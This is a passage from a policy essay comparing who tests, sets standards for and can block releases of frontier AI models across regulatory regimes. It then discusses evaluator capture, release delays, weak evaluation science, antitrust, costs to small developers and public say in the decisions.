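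| UK AI Security Institute, CAISSI | Developer and the government testers | Developer | Developer | Neither body |
| White House accord | Developer and an evaluator it works with | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| SB 53 and the laws it inspired in New York and Illinois | Developer, with checks by the state | Developer, within duties set by law | Developer | No direct power, but the state can enforce the law's duties |
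| SB 813, as introduced | Private certifying bodies | Those bodies, under state supervision | Developer, since certification is voluntary | Nobody, though a developer can lose its certificate |
| AB 1405, as introduced | Auditors enrolled with the state | Not covered | Developer | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | EU law | Developer | European Commission |
| Chinese registration | Developer, with official checks | Government | Government, in practice | Government |
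| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body | The body, if membership is compulsory | The body could coordinate a slowdown |
| Hinton's drug-style authority | Developer, with official checks | The authority | The authority | The authority |
| Musk's cross-testing | Rival developers | Not specified | Developer | Nobody |
| US drugs | Company, with official checks | Food and Drug Administration | Food and Drug Administration | Food and Drug Administration |
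| US aircraft | Manufacturer, partly on the FAA's behalf | FAA | FAA | FAA |
| US cars | Manufacturer, with official checks after sale | Highway safety agency | Manufacturer | Highway safety agency |
| US weapons | Military testers, under an independent office | Pentagon | Pentagon leaders, after the office reports | Pentagon leaders |

Current Western rules for AI most resemble those for cars, but they lack the technical standards that make a car maker's self-certification enforceable. Europe has added a power similar to recall.

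### Objections to outside control

Evaluators may come to depend on the companies they judge. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise and how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR has also publicly disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with those staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in so small a field. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the Californian office that receives reports under SB 53.

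None of this proves that the evaluators' judgements are biased, and the alternative is usually a decision by the company's own executives, who have a much larger stake. The risk of capture is a stronger reason to adopt specific safeguards than to leave developers alone. Evaluators can have funding that no single company controls, employees can wait before moving between evaluators and developers, and several teams can examine the same model. OpenAI's agreements include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An authority that can approve releases needs such rules more than METR does, because a company gains more by influencing it.

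Delaying a release harms people whom a better model would have helped, and the length of the delay depends partly on when the review starts. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after its first public warning about the model's hacking abilities. An evaluator who had followed the model through training could have done much of a 20-day assessment in those weeks, whereas a regulator who first saw it at the end would have delayed the release by most of a month. Reviews should also have a faster process for urgent repairs, such as fixing a hole in the model's own safeguards, or the rules will keep the worse version in use.

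The most serious difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. An authority would have to reject every model if it demanded proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate. If it accepted whatever tests existed, it would be giving models official approval on weak evidence, and customers might then do less checking of their own.

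Developers already make release decisions on the same weak evidence an outside authority would have. Giving the decision to an authority changes who gets the benefit of the doubt, and it doesn't require better science. The authority can begin with questions that current methods can answer, such as whether a new model does worse than its predecessor on agreed tests, whether the monitoring stops planted failures, and whether the company can switch the system off. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on a comparison like the first of these. Weak evidence is still a problem for a formal veto, because a company that loses a billion dollars to a refusal will want to know which standard it failed, and a court may ask too.

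Antitrust law complicates schemes run by the companies themselves. If the largest laboratories agreed on when to release their models, a court could treat them as competitors restricting supply. Agreeing on common test methods carries much less legal risk, since American law is fairly lenient towards bodies that set technical standards. FINRA can discipline its members largely because a government agency supervises it. Hassabis's proposed body could probably publish tests without new legislation, but its power to coordinate a slowdown would be much more secure legally if Congress granted it explicitly.

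Finally, rules can protect large firms from smaller competitors. A review that costs $10 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company's model can be dangerous too, particularly if it starts from weights that a larger company has published. Public funding for the tests would help more, because a small developer could be held to the same standard without having to pay for them. It would also stop the largest laboratories from funding, and perhaps shaping, the tests that determine who may compete with them.

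### Whether the people at risk should have a say

Another complaint is that the people who may be harmed never agreed to the risk, and better measurement wouldn't resolve it. A patient can ask whether software wrote her letter and perhaps refuse it, but someone whose bank account is emptied by a hacker with an AI agent had no such choice and may never have used AI. Hatheway accepts that Anthropic may have tried to decide well when it withheld Mythos Preview, but she objects to relying on the discretion of a few executives even when they do decide well. A cautious decision by one chief executive doesn't assure the public that the next will be cautious too.

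The public can help decide how safe AI systems must be even if most people can't judge a safety case or an elicitation probability. Elected representatives can decide how safe bridges must be and leave engineers to show that a design complies. The four powers make a similar division possible for AI. Specialists would measure, while elected bodies would set the standard, or appoint people to set it and answer for it. People with a direct stake can also take part more closely. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, includes patients' representatives on some of the committees that advise it on new drugs.

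Polls show that the public cares about AI, but they don't make clear who it thinks should decide whether a model is released. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of those voters may have been more concerned about electricity bills than about unreliable models. Hatheway cites an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. Wary people might want a regulator or an independent laboratory to decide, or might want a ban, and some might trust their own government less than OpenAI. Pollsters could learn more by describing a specific decision, such as whether to release a model with a known failure rate, and asking separately who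 should test the model, who should set the acceptable failure rate and who should be able to block the release.

The new Democratic majorities in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies, so American voters may soon have more influence over these decisions. People in other countries will use the same models, and criminals can use them against people anywhere. People abroad can't vote in American elections, and unless their own governments can restrict a model, they depend on a decision made by a foreign company under foreign law.
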